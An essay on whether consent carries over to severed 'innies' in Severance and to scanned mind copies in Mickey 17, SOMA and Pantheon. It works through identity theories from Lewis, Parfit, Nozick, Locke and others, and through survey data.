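In "Cold Harbor" Mark's outie needs his innie's help and has to ask for it. He has learned that Gemma is alive, but only his innie can move around the severed floor and reach her. Devon takes him to a cabin at the birthing retreat, where he becomes his innie whenever he steps inside. The two selves record messages for each other on a camcorder, and Mark walks in and out of the cabin so each can answer.

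The outie wants the innie's help with the rescue, which would also bring Lumon down. In return he offers reintegration, which would preserve the innie's memories in a single combined Mark. The innie doesn't trust the offer. He has about two years of memories and the outie has several decades, so he expects to lose his identity and independence in the merger. He also points out that Helena would never reintegrate with Helly, whom he loves, so Helly would cease to exist if Lumon fell.

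This is far better consent than a recorded statement, because the innie hears the plan in advance and can question or refuse it. But he cannot hold his outie to the bargain once Gemma is free. The Ringer (2025) observes that the people using innie Mark could now just as easily be his outie and Devon as Lumon.

The innie storms off, and the next day he does half of what they wanted. He gets Gemma through the door to the exit stairwell, where she becomes herself again and screams for him to follow, but he goes back to Helly. The season ends with the innie keeping a body that the outie had agreed to give up only during office hours.

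When Dylan submits a resignation request, his outie replies that he is glad Dylan exists and leaves the decision to him. Helena could have given Helly the same choice at any time.

### The outie decides and the innie pays

Jimmy Alfonso Licon's *To Thine Own Selves Be True* analyses severance as a principal–agent problem, which can arise when one party acts on behalf of another and their incentives differ. One of his examples is a banker who makes money from decisions that hurt the client. In severance, the outie is the agent, who decides whether to have the operation and whether to keep the job, and who gets the pay. The innie is the principal, who lives with the confinement and monotony that result.

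The comparison is useful, but it makes the outie look better than it should. A client chooses a banker and can dismiss one who performs badly, whereas an innie comes into existence with the outie already acting as its agent and cannot appoint another. The outie is therefore more like a child's guardian, except that this guardian lives off the child's labour.

Licon also argues that severance builds in ignorance. People often avoid learning how their choices harm others, but ordinarily they have to make an effort to look away or find excuses. The chip makes that effort unnecessary. An outie can sincerely believe in treating people well, because all the evidence to the contrary is in memories the outie can't reach. Burt's speech fits this description almost perfectly. Helena fits it badly, since she has watched her innie beg on video. She kept refusing after the first request ended her ignorance,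 so the incentives must explain most of her refusal.

Licon proposes the Golden Rule as a remedy. Outies are unusually well placed to imagine what their innies would want, since they share a brain and a temperament. He adds that outies also have a selfish reason to follow the rule, because innies judge them by the food, the freedom and the managers' tone at work, and innies who feel exploited resist. But Lumon controls all three. Apart from resigning, Mark's outie mainly controls how much he drinks the night before, which does affect his innie, who turns up looking hungover.

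Still, Licon doesn't think severance is always wrong. He suggests it could be acceptable where both selves would endorse it on reflection, and he distinguishes treating the innie as a moral stakeholder from treating the innie as a tool. One exception he offers is Burt, whose severance he reads as a spiritual discipline that turns part of the self towards God. The other is an imagined security operative who undergoes severance so that nobody can force secrets out of the self who doesn't know them.

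Helly clearly fails this test. She objects from her first hour, and more reflection only makes her more determined. The test also suggests that Helena's conduct became indefensible once she had read the first resignation request. Before the operation she might reasonably have hoped that her innie would be content, as Irving is for three years, but she could no longer hope so after reading the request.

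Burt's case is less clear than Licon allows. His innie seems happy, loves the company's paintings and might well endorse having lived, but he might not endorse how his life ended, without warning, just after he had fallen in love, and on a date that a stranger chose. Burt's outie treated the innie as having a stake in the afterlife but gave him no say in his life on earth. No one told the innie that he existed to get part of someone else into heaven, so he never found out whether that would delight or appall him.

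The operative's case is no clearer. If enemies capture and torture the ignorant self, his ignorance keeps the secret safe but leaves him unable to end the torture by talking.

### How a split differs from a scan

When a copy refuses to work, whoever runs it can pause it or let it live somewhere pleasant, like the ARK in *SOMA*. But an innie shares a body with an outie, who wants it back at the end of the workday. If Helena resigns, her innie, Helly, ceases to exist. Helly demanded that resignation in her first week and would have welcomed the result, but by "Cold Harbor" she has Mark and a life she wants to keep.

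The Overtime Contingency and the cabin show that innies can wake up outside the office, so with the right equipment Helena could quit and still let Helly live on weekends. Resignation is fatal to an innie partly because outies don't want to give up any of their own time.

Sharing a body also puts the outie at risk. On her first day, Helly throws a speaker at Mark's head. His outie finds a restaurant voucher in his car, along with a card giving the false explanation that he slipped while carrying boxes. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 3* (2022) describes a television interview in which the host raises the case of a woman who became pregnant at work within a month of her company adopting severance. Lumon's spokeswoman replies that critics want to save people from their own choices. But the outie didn't choose to become pregnant, and she can't remember whether her innie did.

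In the second season, Helena exploits the body she shares with Helly by going down to the severed floor and pretending to be her. As The A.V. Club recounts, she sleeps with Mark's innie without telling him who she is. He has agreed to sleep with Helly, who has not agreed to any of this and finds out only when he tells her afterwards.

However, sharing a body gives innies some power over their outies. The only harm Greta's copy in "White Christmas" could do to Greta was to make her toast badly. Helly can get a camera by threatening to cut off her own fingers, because they are also Helena's.

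The benefits return to the same body too. Greta's copy never tastes the toast it makes, whereas Lumon's wages feed and house the body that Helly works in. Mark tells Helly that innies don't experience sleep but can enjoy its effects, such as looser shoulders. This is a benefit, but a small one compared with having evenings, weekends and a family.

Mark's outie wanted severance so that he could forget his wife for eight hours a day, but he isn't there for those hours. His innie lives through them without the memory but still with some of the grief. In a session with Ms Casey, whom he doesn't recognise as his wife, he makes a tree out of clay, not long after his outie stopped his car on a dark road to cry beside a tree.

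## The view that the copy is the person who agreed

Lumon could reply that it has never used one person's consent to put another to work. If Helly is Helena, then Helena took a dull job that she does during the day and forgets at night. The company that scanned the woman on Monday could likewise call the copy's refusal on Friday a change of mind.

The two companies need different accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. The best argument that a copy is the person who signed is based on the signer's memories, while the best argument that an innie is that person is based on the signer's body. Someone could accept both arguments by holding that either kind of continuity is enough, but they would have to explain how one person can have two successors at once.

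### A copy that remembers signing

On Friday the copy remembers reading the form, deciding that the fee was worth it, and signing. The woman at home has exactly the same memories, and neither can tell by introspection which of them signed. The copy also inherits the intention behind the signature.

The philosopher Eric Olson sets out the reasoning for this view, although he rejects its main assumption. The thoughts and character of a person in a computer would resemble yours and come from them, much as your thoughts and character today come from those you had yesterday. If such continuity is enough for a person to go on existing, the person in the computer would be you.

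The difficulty is that the woman at home has the same continuity with the person who signed. The rule against branching allows only one successor at a time. Applied strictly, it implies that the woman at home stops being the person who signed as soon as the company starts the file, and becomes that person again if the company deletes it. The rule also makes sense of Mark Sarang's suicide in *SOMA*, since his death left his copy as his only successor.

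Defenders of *branching identity* drop the rule and say that both successors continue the original. People survive the surgical removal of half the brain. If you would survive as either half alone, it seems odd that you would not survive just because surgeons kept the other half alive too. On this view, Sarang's suicide achieved nothing, because the copy was already as much his continuation as it could be.

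Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, recommends asking which past person each living person once was. The answer is the same for the copy and the woman at home. Wiley objects to calling only one of them a copy, and compares the scan to cell division, which leaves two cells and no original. He also compares a person to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a single pattern that many manuscripts can carry. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* applies the same distinction between a pattern and its instances to legal and moral responsibility.

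Consent, however, concerns the future: on Monday the woman wants to know whether she will be the one at the desk. Wiley thinks that questions about who you will become are badly formed. On this view, the most anyone can tell her is that someone at a desk and someone at home will each remember being her. The form could fairly say this, and it would be much more honest than Catherine's coin toss.

The view also has a logical problem. If the copy were strictly identical to the signer, it would have waived whatever she waived. But the copy and the woman at home can't both be strictly identical to the signer, just as Lefty and Righty can't both be you. Wiley accepts this and treats personal identity as a looser, one-way relation from a later person to an earlier one. On that account, a waiver doesn't automatically pass from the earlier person to the later one, so the company still has to show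 that the copy is bound by the agreement it remembers making.

Another argument starts from a procedure that many people expect they would survive, in which tiny devices gradually replace the neurons in a living brain. A patient who went through this would presumably still owe her mortgage. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) imagine speeding the procedure up. Finishing in a hundred days already means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day means replacing a million a second. They see no rate at which the patient would become someone else, so replacing every neuron at once should make no difference. They don't think distance matters either. Each device sits some tens of microns from the neuron it replaces, and over billions of neurons these distances add up to hundreds of kilometres. The patient should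 therefore also survive if the new brain is built on the other side of the room.

This argument shows at most that people survive either all of the procedures or none of them, and a pessimist could conclude that they survive none. It also assumes that if two brains are physically identical, a difference in their histories can't make them belong to different people. But history sometimes matters to what a thing is. For example, a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is physically identical to a real one. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that it is rational to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. Wiley and Koene also deliberately leave out cases in which the original survives, so their argument is more useful for David Kim in *Pantheon*, whose brain the scanner destroyed, than for Acevedo or Greta.

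### Lewis and the shared signature

The philosopher David Lewis's account allows both successors to be signers without loosening the concept of identity. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he treats a person as spread out in time and made up of person-stages, brief slices that each do for a moment what a person does. Some stages are linked by mental continuity and connectedness, which he calls the R-relation. A person is a maximal collection of stages that are all R-related to one another, meaning that no stage outside the collection is R-related to all the stages in it.

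Suppose we take one stage from Monday, when the woman signs, and two from Friday, one at home and one at the company. Monday's stage is R-related to both of Friday's, but Friday's stages are not R-related to each other, because neither has inherited anything from the other. So no single person can include all three. The stages form two maximal collections, one running from Monday to Friday at home and the other from Monday to Friday at the company. Each collection is a person, and the two people share every stage before the scan. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares such people to roads that share a first stretch and then fork.

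It sounds strange to say that two people sat in the office on Monday. *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999) explains Lewis's answer, which is that we normally count people by identity at a time rather than by strict identity. The two shared all their stages on Monday, so a receptionist who counted one visitor counted correctly.

If Lewis is right, the copy already existed when the woman agreed. The person who woke up at the company on Friday had been alive for as long as she had and signed along with her, so the copy can't complain that someone else gave its consent.

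Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, applies the account to a case close to scanning, which he takes from a novel by Justin Leiber. A machine records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, someone plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis puts the split at the moment of recording. One person dies in the accident soon afterwards, and the other survives with a gap in time and a new body.

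Lewis also considers what the two people can want before the split. Their shared stage "does the thinking for both", so it can't want one thing for the first person and something else for the second. If they know that the split is coming, they can't each have the ordinary wish (let me survive). Their wish has to be plural, either weak (let at least one of us survive) or strong (let all of us survive). He thinks the weak wish is the important one.

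Lewis was writing about survival, but consent seems to work similarly. On Monday the woman can't agree that the copy will do the filing while *she* goes home, because her thought belongs equally to both people. She can agree only that one of them will do the filing and the other will go home with the fee. This is probably the best case for holding the copy to the form. It is as if two friends had agreed that one of them would wash up, before either knew which. Neither could set terms that favoured themselves, and whoever has to wash up can't object that someone else made the agreement for them.

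Real signers rarely have such a thought, though. Greta expects to eat the toast, and Simon expects to reach the ARK. When people don't foresee a split, Lewis says, the "me" in their wish to survive doesn't refer to anyone, because it presupposes that there is only one of them. His solution is to attribute the weak plural wish to them as well. It is much harder to attribute to Greta an unspoken agreement that one of two Gretas would become a servant, because she would probably have cancelled the order if she had seen it that way.

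Even if everyone accepts that the copy is a co-signer, this may work against the company, because a co-signer has as much right to withdraw as the other signer. If the copy later refuses, it withdraws consent that the company said it needed and had. The original can't overrule that refusal, any more than one patient can insist on another's operation. Whether signers can give up this right in advance is a separate question. The copy could also ask for a share of the fee, and perhaps of the original's house, since on this view it has owned the house for as long as she has.

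Lewis's account also limits the copy's consent to what the original agreed to before the scan. Acevedo permitted the 80-odd duplicates afterwards, when his copies no longer shared his stages, so they had no part in that decision. Simon's second permission in *SOMA*, which let Munshi keep the scan for research, also came after the scan. On Lewis's account, the copy that wakes up in 2104 agreed only to the experimental treatment it remembers sitting down for.

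### Mickey 17

Bong Joon-ho's film *Mickey 17* (2025), based on a novel by Edward Ashton, turns something like Leiber's system into a job. To escape a murderous loan shark, Mickey Barnes joins an expedition to colonise another planet. He signs up as an "Expendable" without reading the paperwork properly. Whenever he dies, the crew print a new body and load it with his stored memories. His crewmates like to ask him what dying feels like. They expose him to radiation outside the ship, and after landing they use him to test for a virus in the air, which kills several Mickeys before the scientists have a vaccine.

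Mickey's consent has ordinary faults. He didn't read the terms, and he signed because he was afraid, although the expedition hadn't threatened him. Apart from those faults, the psychological argument supports extending his consent through the first sixteen deaths. Each new Mickey remembers signing up, and only one exists at a time, so he counts as the same man even under the rule against branching. A bodily criterion implies that none of the copies agreed, since only the first body belonged to the man who signed.

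Then Mickey 17 falls into a crevasse and the crew, assuming he is dead, print Mickey 18. Mickey 17 makes it back to the ship and finds his replacement in his bed. They remember the same contract, but Mickey 18 is much angrier and soon tries to kill him. The rules forbid "multiples", so both are now in danger. Mickey 17 used to expect that when he died he would carry on as the next Mickey, but now he thinks he would be dead and only Mickey 18 would carry on.

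On Lewis's account this had been true all along. Every backup was a split, and every death ended the life of someone who had signed, while another signer lived on. Nobody noticed, because the two had never been awake together. Lewis can also explain why Mickey 17 is so frightened even though the weak wish, that at least one of them survive, will be fulfilled. Before the backup, Mickey could only want something for all of his successors together. Afterwards Mickey 17 shares his thoughts with nobody, so he can want to survive himself. The copy at the company is in the same position on Friday. It took part in a shared decision on Monday, and it now has a wish that the woman at home doesn't share.

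### Beings who never signed anything

On Lewis's account, there are extra signers, but there also seem to be countless beings who never signed. If a person is a long run of stages, there are also shorter runs within it, such as the one that began when you woke up this morning and will end at lunch. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls these shorter runs *personites*, and Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument that they matter morally.

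Johnston imagines a person who comes into existence fully formed one morning and dies at lunch. Such a person would have moral status. Your personite from this morning could be exactly like that person in itself, differing only in what came before and after it. Johnston thinks that a difference outside a being can't determine whether it has moral status, so your personite has moral status too.

If you study Hungarian for a trip next year, a personite that ends this winter does the grammar exercises but never takes the trip. If you keep a promise, personites that began after you made it share the effort, although they promised nothing. If a patient signs a consent form on Monday for surgery on Friday, a personite that began on Wednesday undergoes the surgery without having agreed to anything. *Are personites a problem for endurantists?* (2020) describes Johnston and Olson as both drawing bizarre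 moral consequences of this kind, and adds that the problem also arises for some views on which people don't have stages as parts.

So a company that relies on Lewis to show that the copy consented may prove too much, because the same metaphysics would make nearly all consent defective, including the patient's.

Kaiserman's solution is that a person is a single stage, which has done or will do things because of its links to other stages. Personites are then collections of people, and matter no more in their own right than any arbitrary collection, such as Kaiserman and Mick Jagger. This view suits the company, because on Friday the copy can truly say that it signed on Monday, in the same sense in which an adult can say that she was once a child, and nobody has to count two people in the chair. But Kaiserman allows several kinds of link. Someone who steps into a teletransporter will survive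 relative to psychological continuity but not relative to bodily continuity. The theory doesn't settle which kind of link should guide us, so it doesn't settle whether the copy signed in the sense that a waiver requires.

*The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply* argues that the problem can return in a form that also threatens Kaiserman's view. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* gives the simpler answer that our moral judgements may survive the discovery of personites. We would still think that Mark may make his own personite learn Hungarian, but that his neighbour may not enrol Mark in the class without his consent.

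That answer seems right about personites, but it doesn't apply to copies. A personite shares every thought with the person it belongs to for as long as it exists, so the two never disagree. On Friday, though, the copy is asking to leave while the woman at home is content with the arrangement.

### Whether people think one person can become two

Many philosophers have assumed that the ordinary idea of a person rules out being in two places at once. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested this assumption in six online experiments with 656 people recruited in the United States. In the first experiment, half the participants read that a man called Derek uses a teletransporter on Earth to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A figure steps out on each planet, each woman hugs the one who arrives, and Derek's house on Earth is empty. The others read a version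 in which a figure arrives only on Venus.

Among those who read about two arrivals, 70% said Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, while 86% of those who read about one arrival said he hugged only his wife. The later experiments changed the story to rule out other explanations, such as reluctance to imagine a mother losing her son.

| Participants | Story | Said Derek did both things | Placed Derek in both places |
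|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | He visits his wife and his mother | 70% | 56% |
| 101 | Surgeons put each half of his brain into a new body | 73% | 51% |
| 101 | He fetches two items of clothing, or his two children | 78% | 81% |
| 154 | The two figures stay for a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% |
| 100 | Both figures gain weight, or one gains and the other loses | 77% | 88% |
| 100 | A shorter story gives exact times | 70% | 79% |

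(In the first, second and last rows, the percentages are for participants whose story had two arrivals or two new bodies.)

So most people don't find it absurd that one person could be in two places, and a copy that says "I signed that form" would probably make sense to them. Support was weakest in the brain transplant case. When Weaver and Turri asked whether both women were hugging the same person who had undergone the operation, the average answer was not reliably above the scale's midpoint.

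The stories also involve less conflict than the cases in this report. Neither Derek is paid for work the other does, and neither tries to back out of what Derek planned. In the experiment that varied the length of the stay, the figures go back into the teletransporter when they have finished. This resembles an example in which Derek Parfit imagines dividing his mind to try two approaches to an exam question and then reuniting it. Even Parfit thought it natural to speak of one person in that case. The wording may matter too, since *One—But Not the Same* points out that "same person" doesn't always mean numerical identity. For example, people say that a friend isn't the same person since the divorce, without meaning that the friend no longer exists.

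*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey of people with a professional interest in the answer. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, for instance by freezing, in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. The researchers invited 46 people who work or have worked in the field, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. One question was whether running a full emulation of the respondent's brain would count as reviving them, with their experience continuing. Sixteen (73%) expected or leaned towards expecting that it would, 13 of them mostly or fully. Five (23%) expected or leaned towards expecting that it would not, four of them mostly or fully, and one respondent was unsure.

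McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it. They cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In another survey, 40.1% of philosophers said that a teletransporter kills its user and 35.2% said that the user survives. The biostasis question also concerns people who have already died, so the answers don't show what respondents would say if the original were still alive.

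One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic too. A copy inherits the original's opinions about identity, so its belief that it signed the consent form is weak evidence that it did.

McKenzie and colleagues also mention the fear of living on a computer under someone else's control, which may be worse for people who expect the emulation to be them. A woman who believes she will be the one at the desk also has a strong reason to read the form's terms carefully, and perhaps to refuse to sign. Signing is much easier for someone who thinks the copy will be somebody else.

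### One organism with two sets of memories

For *Severance*, the argument starts from *animalism*, the view that each of us is a living human organism and exists for as long as that organism does. In *Précis of The Human Animal*, Olson (2008) argues that philosophers often misstate the problem of identity by asking what makes a person at one time the same as a person at another. That wording leaves out the possibility that you were once a foetus, which had no thoughts or memories. Olson doesn't deny that the non-biological events in our lives are important, but thinks they are "not relevant to our persistence over time."

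Lumon's chip doesn't interrupt breathing or digestion, so the same organism takes the lift down in the morning and back up in the evening. Animalists think a person is an organism, so for them Helena is the woman who reads the apology 1,072 times, and the fingers Helly threatens to cut off are Helena's own. This doesn't help with scans, because Acevedo's copy isn't an organism and so, on this view, never signed anything.

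Belief in souls can lead to the same verdict. Travis (2025), in *Persons Don't Disintegrate*, argues from a Christian standpoint that a person is a body and an immaterial soul, and that severance fragments one person's mind without creating a second person. Burt's pastor thinks instead that the innie has a separate soul, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell who is right. Travis adds that whoever consents to severance would be responsible for what the other self does, much as people are responsible for harm they do when drunk. That is plausible about blame, but it doesn't show what others may do to the innie. A drunk man may have to pay for a window he breaks, but it is still wrong to ignore him when he says no.

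If innie and outie are one person, consenting to severance resembles consenting to a painful procedure under a drug that prevents any memory of it. Patients given one such drug, midazolam, a common sedative for stomach and bowel examinations, may answer questions and wince during the examination but remember little or nothing of it later.

An older practice comes even closer to Gabby's severed childbirth. In the early twentieth century, doctors in Freiburg gave women in labour morphine and scopolamine, a combination known as "twilight sleep". The drugs dulled the memory of the pain more than the pain itself. Some women screamed and thrashed so much that staff restrained them, but many women were delighted afterwards. In 1914, American women campaigned for the method.

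Women given twilight sleep often couldn't remember giving birth, but nobody thinks that a second woman gave birth in their place. Parfit tests the same intuition in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case "My Past or Future Operations". He imagines needing painful surgery without an anaesthetic, because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards a drug will remove his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up in bed, and a nurse tells him that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today, but she can't remember which. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten hours.

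Parfit uses the case to show that we care more about future pain than past pain. The case also suggests that forgetting a pain doesn't make it someone else's. If it did, the patient wouldn't worry about the hour of pain still to come, since he will forget that too.

However, Helly loses her memories before the pain starts, while Parfit's patient loses them afterwards. Bernard Williams discusses a case where the memory loss comes first in "The Self and the Future" (1970). He imagines someone telling him that he will be tortured tomorrow, and that he will lose all his memories beforehand. Knowing that he will lose his memories doesn't comfort him. But Williams also describes a similar procedure as two people exchanging bodies, and then it seems natural to expect to go wherever your memories go. So these reactions give the animalist some support, but it isn't very firm.

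The animalist view would also remove much of the reason for being severed. If animalism is true, Mark's outie lives through the hours at Lumon that he wanted to miss, bored and still grieving, and merely forgets them every evening. His consent would be his own, but he would have given it while seriously misunderstanding what he was getting, and Lumon encourages that misunderstanding by selling severance as a way to leave work at work.

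Helly also differs from the patient on midazolam, who usually remembers arriving at the hospital and why he came, and expects to go home the same day. If he clearly asks the doctor to stop, the doctor has to take the request seriously. Helly wakes up on the table without knowing how she got there, why she came or whether she will go home. When she asks to stop, Lumon passes her request to Helena, who has no memory of the work. For an animalist, Helly and Helena are one woman who gives two answers, and Lumon acts on the one she gives outside work.

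## The view that the copy is someone else

The copy could give the company a much simpler answer on Friday. The woman who signed the form is at home, and she had no power to sign for anyone else. This argument has three steps:

1. Consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it.
2. The copy is a different person from the original.
3. So the original's consent waives none of the copy's claims.

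A person can waive only their own rights, so if the copy is someone else, the original can't waive the copy's rights. Parents can agree to some things for their young children, but whether an original has similar authority over a copy is a separate question.

If the argument works, the quality of the form doesn't matter. Even if the company had told the woman everything and given her a month to think, it would be in the same position towards the copy as a company that had never asked. It might have some other justification for running the copy, but it couldn't rely on her signature.

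The argument also takes away the copy's claim to what the original had. On Lewis's account, the copy was a co-signer with a claim to part of the fee and the house. If the copy is someone else, it has no house, savings or marriage, though it remembers them vividly.

### One signer on Monday, two people on Friday

The copy is easiest to see as a different person when it and the original can talk to each other. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines travelling regularly to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner has recorded him without destroying him, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars by intercom. But the new scanner damages hearts, and he will probably die within days. His replica tries to console him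 with the same thoughts that Parfit recently offered a dying friend, and Parfit discovers how little they help. The replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself, and will feel nothing when Parfit's heart fails. The replica will live for another forty years.

Parfit believes the replica is clearly someone else, but he argues that this matters less than people think. The woman and her copy are separate in the same ways, and they also disagree about whether the work should continue.

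Separate experiences and conflicting wishes don't prove there are two people, though. Parfit also describes epileptic patients whose surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of their brains. One complained that when he embraced his wife, his left hand sometimes pushed her away. Parfit thinks it isn't a real question whether such a patient is one person with a divided mind or two people sharing a body.

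Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* discusses neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe's proposal for uploading a mind. Surgeons would separate the two halves of a patient's brain and connect each half to an artificial hemisphere. Once the patient's consciousness had spread into the artificial hemispheres, the surgeons would detach them and join them to each other. That could leave three conscious minds, one in each half of the original brain and one in the artificial brain. They can't all be numerically identical to the patient, since one could die while the others lived. The post compares this to an early embryo splitting into twins.

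The same logic applies on Friday. If exactly one person signed on Monday, she can't be both the woman at home and the copy at the desk. Choosing the copy would be bizarre, since the woman left the building with the same body and brain she brought in. So either the woman is the signer or neither of them is, and either way the copy never signed. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that two people signed, as Lewis does, or treat identity as a looser relation, as Wiley does.

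### Guy Fawkes and the second upload

That reasoning works only if the woman is still alive. In *Pantheon* the scan kills David Kim, so his upload has no living original to compete with. But Bernard Williams published an argument in 1957 that implies even David's upload is someone else.

In passages quoted in Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011), Williams imagines that a man called Charles wakes up with a new character and claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who plotted to blow up Parliament in 1605. Everything he says that historians can check is correct, and the rest is plausible and even explains some facts that had puzzled them. Williams argues that Charles still isn't Fawkes, because the same thing could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once. Since neither brother has the better claim, neither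 is Fawkes. Robert's condition has nothing to do with the relation between Charles and Fawkes, so Charles isn't Fawkes even if nothing unusual happens to Robert.

Robert's case is far-fetched, but a scan is easy to duplicate, as Acevedo's was. If Logorhythms ran David's scan twice, two uploads would remember agreeing to the scan. By Williams's reasoning, neither would be David, so a single upload isn't David either, and David's consent doesn't cover what the company does to it.

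The argument assumes that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one can't depend on what happens to somebody else. Critics pointed out that this assumption would also count against bodily criteria, because a body could split like an amoeba. Williams replied that a body produced by splitting has a different history from one that never split. His critics were not satisfied, but the reply shows why scans are especially vulnerable to his argument. If a technician starts the same scan again in another room, the first upload's history doesn't change.

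### Nozick's closest continuer

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that to be something later is to be its *closest continuer*, so whether a copy is the original woman can depend on who else exists. The reading notes *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) reproduce long extracts. A continuer of the woman has to grow out of her, not merely resemble her. If molecules elsewhere in the universe happened to fall into the exact arrangement of her brain, the result would be a lookalike. To be her, a continuer also has to be close enough to her and closer than any rival, so if two rivals tie, neither is her.

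Nozick illustrates this with an old puzzle about a ship. Its owner replaces the planks one at a time, while someone else stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Either ship would have been the original if it had been the only one. When both exist, the one that continues the original more closely is the original, and if neither does, the original no longer exists. The theory leaves open how to weigh continuity against having the same planks, or a person's body against their mind.

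If the woman goes home after the scan, she still has her body, memories and character, while the copy has only the memories and character. She is therefore the closest continuer, and the copy is someone else. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024) applies the theory to destructive scans as well. The paper treats identity as a set of psychological, biological and spatiotemporal connections, and whoever has the most of them is you. Once the scanner has destroyed your brain, the upload has no competitor, so on this account you survive as the upload.

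On the closest continuer theory, two uploads could be exactly alike and run on identical computers, yet only one would have signed the form, because its scanner killed the original while the other's spared her. Brown admits that a rule against branching is arbitrary but accepts it because the theory handles difficult cases well. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends the theory as a form of externalism, on which facts outside a person partly determine who that person is, and presents it as solving a problem that theories without such facts can't.

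Externalism has some strange results. If Nozick is right, the employee could truthfully tell the copy on Friday that it should be glad the scanner spared the woman, because otherwise the copy would never have existed and the woman would be sitting at its desk.

### Whether consent could depend on the original's death

Suppose two women sign the same consent form at different clinics, and only one clinic's scanner destroys the brain. Both copies later refuse the same work for the same reasons. On Nozick's theory, the copy whose original died is the woman who signed, so she is going back on her own agreement, while the other copy never made one. A company that wanted its forms to bind copies would then have a reason to kill the people it scanned.

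Distant events sometimes change what we may do to someone. A woman whose husband dies abroad becomes free to marry again, even before she hears the news, because the marriage was a bond with him. But the copy is complaining about the work, and the original's death doesn't make the work any more bearable.

A destructive scan gives the signer more reason to read the terms carefully, so David Kim's agreement may deserve more respect than Greta's. But this depends on what each expected, and David would have been just as careful if he had been wrong about who would wake up.

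Timing makes it even harder to judge consent by Nozick's theory. He imagines that surgeons move half of an ill patient's brain into a new body, and the old body lingers for an hour, two days or two weeks. If the old body had died at once, the patient would have survived in the new one. It seems unfair, Nozick writes, for someone "to be doomed by an echo of his former self." He thinks the patient can survive in the new body if the two overlap for a minute, but not if they overlap for three years.

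One solution he considers is that the patient moves to the new body when the old one dies. If the same were true of scans and consent followed identity, a copy could start work on Friday without being a party to the agreement and become a party to it on Sunday, when the original died. The copy wouldn't feel any different, and it might not even know about the death.

Nozick found a similar problem with punishment. On another solution, the patient doesn't exist during the overlap. Someone in the new body could then commit a crime during those days, planning to say later that he hadn't existed at the time. Nozick thinks we may surely punish him anyway. If responsibility doesn't have to follow identity here, consent probably doesn't have to either.

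He also imagines a beamer with a switch that sets whether it dematerialises travellers or leaves them behind. Dematerialising costs far more, so he wonders, without deciding, whether people might choose the cheaper setting and arrange their own deaths some other way. Mark Sarang does roughly this in *SOMA* when he kills himself after being copied. Even if his suicide helped him survive as his copy, it is hard to believe that it also bound the copy to every agreement he had signed.

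### Locke's day and night persons

In *Severance* the body stays the same, but the innie can't remember agreeing to anything. John Locke described a very similar case in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He imagined two consciousnesses using one body, one always by day and the other by night. They are "incommunicable", meaning neither can remember the other's experiences as its own. Locke thought the day man and the night man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

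This depends on Locke's distinction between a *man*, who is a living human body, and a *person*, who is a thinking being that can recognise past actions as its own. The day man and the night man are one man but two persons. Locke calls "person" a *forensic* term, one we use to assign actions and their merit. He thinks punishing the waking Socrates for thoughts he had while asleep, and was never aware of when awake, would be as wrong as punishing one twin for what the other did. Locke doesn't discuss consent, but his view extends to it naturally. Helly doesn't remember making Helena's decision, so it is hard to see how Helena's signature could waive Helly's claims.

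Locke considers the objection that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, even if they have forgotten it. He answers that a court can prove what someone did but can't prove that they have really forgotten. Lumon doesn't have this excuse, because it put the chip in Helena's head and knows that Helly can't remember signing.

In the first season, Mark's outie insists that there is no "other one" and that he does the job himself. Writing for the Blog of the APA in December 2025, the philosopher Bertha Alvarez Manninen says he could defend this by appealing to animalism. She also says the innies gradually come to see their outies as different people, and she thinks the two Marks' quarrel over the camcorder makes it clear that they are. The quarrel is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a chip that blocked one man's memories might also make him feel like two people.

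Locke's test also leaves out most of what innies and outies share. Helly has Helena's language and stubbornness, and Mark's innie carries some of his outie's grief. As Manninen notes, Dylan's outie isn't surprised that his innie loves the same woman, since they have the same physiology. Many later philosophers who follow Locke count beliefs, habits and character as well as memories, partly because a test based on memory alone can give contradictory results. Brown retells Thomas Reid's example of a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general should also be the boy, but he fails the test because he doesn't remember the flogging.

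Reintegration creates the same difficulty in *Severance*. Once Petey has both sets of memories, he is the same person as both his innie and his outie by Locke's test, even though they were different people by the same test.

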